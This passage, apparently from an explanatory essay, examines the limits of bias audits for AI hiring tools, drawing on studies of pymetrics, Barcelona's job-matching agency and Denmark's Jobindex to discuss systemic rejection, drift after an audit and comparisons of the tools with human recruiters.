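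Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the tool ranks ten men first and ten women next. If the audit counts the top 20 as selected, the impact ratio is 1.0. But a recruiter who interviews in ranked order and fills the job after eight interviews will have interviewed only men.

An auditor who calculated the ratio at every cut-off would catch this. It is harder to measure how a low rank or score affects the people who see it. An interviewer who knows that a candidate came 18th may judge the same answer more harshly than if the candidate had come second. The audit would count the candidate as selected in either case.

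The effect of a ranking also depends on how many people apply. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research in which recruiters had fewer applications and shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of the ranking between 18% and 31% of the time. Recruiters with 2,404 applications, the average for a position in the pymetrics records, can't read them all. A low rank that recruiters at a small company might overrule could therefore be a final rejection at a large one.

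### One step in a longer process

Other decisions shape the applicant pool before the tool scores anyone. Galdón-Clavell cites experiments in which women saw fewer online adverts for high-paying jobs than men did, and in which an advert for science and technology careers reached fewer women although the advertiser had targeted neither sex. If an advert brings in 800 men and 200 women and the tool advances 20% of each, the impact ratio is 1.0, but 160 men and 40 women go forward.

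Small disadvantages can also add up in the hiring stages after the tool. Suppose women pass the tool, the recruiter's review and the interview at 0.9 times the rate of men at each stage. Each stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which does not. An auditor who examined only the tool would report 0.9.

Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona's job-matching service shows how much can happen between registration and hiring. It covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages:

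1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms.
4. The analyst searches the TalentClue platform.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

Women's share of hires was about the same as their share of registrations, but the shortlists were less even:

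| Comparison | Ratio of shortlisting rates |
|---|---|
| Women to men, jobs paying under €15,000 | 1.01 |
| Women to men, €15,000 to €24,000 | 0.79 |
| Women to men, over €24,000 | 0.83 |
| Women to men, part-time jobs | 1.03 |
| Women to men, full-time jobs | 0.76 |
| Women to men, candidates aged 46 to 55 | 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates to men | 0.30 |
| Candidates from other EU countries to Spanish candidates | 0.57 |

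In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than men's, and women were behind men in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who are 15.6% of the city's labor force, did not appear in the records. They may never have registered, analysts may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

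Some of these results are much better supported than others. The figure for non-binary candidates is based on 285 records, of which about ten led to a shortlist. The comparison by country of origin doesn't account for language skills or for whether Spain recognizes a person's qualifications. The records contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so the audit could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform's search and the analysts' choices. TalentClue let analysts filter people by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did.

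Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found this system non-discriminatory. An auditor who compared only registrations with hires would have reached that conclusion, but one who examined the shortlists separately by type of job would have found some of the same disparities. Neither would have found the cause, and the agency can't fix a problem in its search terms if it doesn't keep a record of them.

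### Changes after the audit

An employer in New York can rely on an audit for a year, even if the software or the cut-off changes. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the regulations give no guidance on whether a small change calls for a new audit.

Suppose an auditor finds in January that a résumé scorer has a ratio of 0.85 for women. In March, the supplier of the scorer's language model replaces the model with a newer one that gives lower scores to people with career breaks, and the ratio falls to 0.70. The employer's website still reports 0.85 until the following January, even though that figure is accurate only for the old model.

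Results can drift even when the software stays the same. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where software recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy to Jobindex's own recruiters. Jobindex did not retrain the model during the 27-month study, yet the ratio of women's to men's chances of appearing among the top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month, or roughly 0.05 over the period. The researchers suggest that this happened because the mix of people in the database had changed.

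In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, and Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or of a deliberate attempt to close it. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same years. That alone would have cut the gap to a little over three points, so women also gained ground relative to men, but the data don't show why. An auditor who would have reported a serious disparity in 2017 might have reported none in 2022.

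### The same people rejected everywhere

Four employers that use tools from the same vendor might all reject the same applicant. Even if all four audits are excellent, none of the auditors could notice the pattern, because each has a record of only one of the four rejections.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* could identify people whom the pymetrics tool recommended for none of the positions they applied for, because pymetrics gave each applicant an ID that stayed the same across employers. The paper calls this systemic rejection. It happened to 10% of those who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten.

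These rates are higher than chance would produce. The researchers compared them with the rates expected if a different, randomly chosen person had applied for each position. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If decisions at that rate were independent, someone who applied for four positions would be rejected from all of them only about 3% of the time. For ten positions, it would be far below 1%.

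The models' decisions were linked because they relied on much of the same information. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for later applications. Someone who played badly because of a poor internet connection could therefore be judged on that result by several employers over 11 months. Also, 42 models each served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers that shared a model would get the same score for both, though few people in the data had done this.

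The team also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for, and got results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to a more realistic range of positions. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only puts an applicant in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

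The 4% figure is uncertain because only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4% of them is about 21 people. The 10% figure is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 applicants. Most applicants (84%) applied for just one position that used pymetrics.

It is less certain that the shared vendor caused the excess. Able employers who had never heard of each other would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, and the study had no measure of how good the applicants were. The researchers offer a comparison with the earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to large US companies:

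| Positions applied for | Rejected everywhere, pymetrics | Rejected everywhere, earlier experiment | Expected in the earlier experiment if decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

In the earlier experiment, applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to at rates close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor. But the experimenters had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were few consistently weak applicants for employers to agree on rejecting. Real applicants differ much more. This weakens the comparison, though the vendor probably accounts for some of the excess because game results and models were shared.

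*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a work of philosophy, defends shared algorithms against part of the charge. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many different algorithms are to all be biased against it, but when employers use different algorithms, members of the group can still be rejected everywhere in other ways. Employers also compete for people, so once one company has hired the top candidate, the next has to choose from those who remain. This competition helps applicants less at the screening stage. The pymetrics models recommended everyone above a fixed score, so an applicant below it did not move up when better candidates found jobs elsewhere.

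People whom every employer rejects may have no remedy under discrimination law, because they need not share a race, sex or age group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* therefore recommends that agencies consider using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, and that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access like the one the EU created for data from very large online platforms.

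### Comparing the tool with recruiters

Suppose a tool advances women at 0.75 times the rate of men, and the recruiters it replaced advanced them at 0.60 times the rate. The tool fails the four-fifths rule even though it improved women's chances relative to men's. If the recruiters' ratio had been 0.95 and the tool's were 0.85, the tool would pass even though it had reduced women's relative chances. New York's audit doesn't include the recruiters' ratio, so a reader can't tell whether the tool made women's position better or worse.

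Experiments can make the comparison, and the tools did better in several recent ones. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a recruiter or with an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. They were also more likely to start the job and stay in it, and those hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and brought out more information relevant to the hiring decision.

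Random assignment makes the experiment strong evidence for AI interviewers, but the AI did not score or reject anyone. *Better Together* (2025), another field experiment, also supports AI interviews and suggests that reports from them may be especially informative for early-career technical jobs, where résumés reveal relatively little.

In a field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, human evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap disappeared when the evaluators could see the applicants' AI scores. Women were also more likely to complete an application if they expected AI to assess it, and a survey suggested that they anticipated bias from human evaluators. The researchers calculated that using the AI would reduce gender diversity only if it were substantially biased against women. An ordinary audit would have missed the effect on who applied, because people who give up partway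 through an application usually have no score.

The Danish results are less favorable to software working alone. For 58,765 vacancies, Kaya and Bogers compared the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, or would have contacted if they had simply followed the software, with the share of available men:

| How Jobindex chose the candidates | Ratio of women's to men's chances |
|---|---|
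| The software's top recommendations, with no recruiter involved | 0.70 |
| Recruiters searching without the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters looking at the recommendations, then searching | 0.85 |

The software's bias toward men may come from training data recorded when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photographs. Recruiters who looked at its recommendations before doing their own searches found the most gender-balanced set of candidates in those searches, with a ratio of 0.88.

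But recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The vacancies in the last two rows may therefore differ in how many women were suitable, which could explain the small gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The comparison between the software and the recruiters is also imperfect, because the first row includes all the vacancies. Kaya works for Jobindex, but the result is unfavorable to the company, since its software did worst when used by itself.

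These studies support using AI to collect information for people who then decide. They offer much less support for using a ranking to reject most applicants without anyone reading their applications, the use that worries critics most. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites earlier research with mixed results on following an algorithm's recommendations. In some studies, employers who followed an algorithm found better or less conventional candidates, but in one, people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone.

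### Reviewing the design

A reviewer who examines a tool before anyone uses it can ask what it predicts, whose data the vendor used and why each feature belongs in the model. Raghavan and colleagues favor this critical review of the whole development process. In the earlier example, a reviewer would probably have noticed that the model used applicants' email provider, and the vendor could have removed that feature before the tool rejected anyone because of it. This kind of review also requires no data on applicants' race or sexual orientation.

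A design review relies on prediction, which can be wrong. Pymetrics built its models to avoid adverse impact, but the later study still found adverse impact in many positions. A design reviewer also depends even more on the vendor's cooperation than an ordinary auditor does, and may learn little from examining a model with thousands of features.

### Monitoring the tool in use

Galdón-Clavell proposes that employers monitor their hiring continuously as well as commissioning periodic audits. An employer would track selection rates at each stage and investigate when a gap passed a set threshold. In the résumé scorer example, the employer could notice the falling ratio in spring instead of the following January. The EU's AI Act will require vendors of hiring systems to monitor them after sale, but employers hold much of the data vendors need. Galdón-Clavell works for the auditing firm Eticas,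 and firms like it could sell continuous monitoring, but the drift in Barcelona and Denmark is still a good reason to do it.

Frequent monitoring produces false alarms. If an employer tests an unbiased tool every month at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Monthly samples can also be too small to reveal real problems. With 100 men and 100 women applying each month, a true difference between selection rates of 40% and 30% would be statistically significant in only about one month in three. Employers can reduce both problems by combining several months of data and setting a stricter threshold, but they will then take longer to notice a sudden change.

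### Auditing the whole process

An audit that follows applicants from the advert to the job offer can reveal disparities that build up over several stages. Such an audit is expensive, and it depends on detailed records. In Barcelona, the auditor had no records of the search terms or of why people were left off a shortlist. An employer needs to start keeping those records now if it wants a useful audit next year.

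In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) examined 40 works on AI in recruitment. None tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together, although the sample was not meant to represent the whole field. Zhao and Wei recommend limiting each claim to what the evidence can support. For example, evidence that a vendor's software can predict past recruiters' choices does not show that it improves hiring.

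Monitoring and record-keeping cannot show how the rejected applicants would have performed. To find out, an employer has to give some of them a chance, as in the example of the 40 random interviews. An employer can also use a random trial to compare the tool with recruiters. This makes a trial the most informative of these remedies for a large employer, though a company that hires five people a year would learn almost nothing from one.

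### The case for auditing past outcomes

Some disparities appear only in real use, which is a reason to audit outcomes even if, as critics of post-hoc audits sometimes imply, checking a finished tool is a poor substitute for building it well. Neither pymetrics's own tests nor the outside auditors revealed how unevenly its models would treat applicants for particular jobs. The researchers discovered this by counting whom the tool had recommended.

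The largest findings so far all came from past outcomes. The Stanford-led team used four years of recommendations, and Galdón-Clavell used five years of an agency's records. Even systemic rejection, which no single employer's auditor can detect, showed up when researchers linked many employers' outcomes. Many of the problems with ordinary audits arise because they cover so little of the record, and auditors could fix that by following people across stages, years and companies.

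Past outcomes are also harder to dispute than a judgment about design. A vendor and a reviewer can disagree indefinitely about whether it is reasonable to measure reaction time. If the tool has recommended 60% of one group and 40% of another for the same job, they can still disagree about why, but the vendor can no longer say that its design prevents such gaps.
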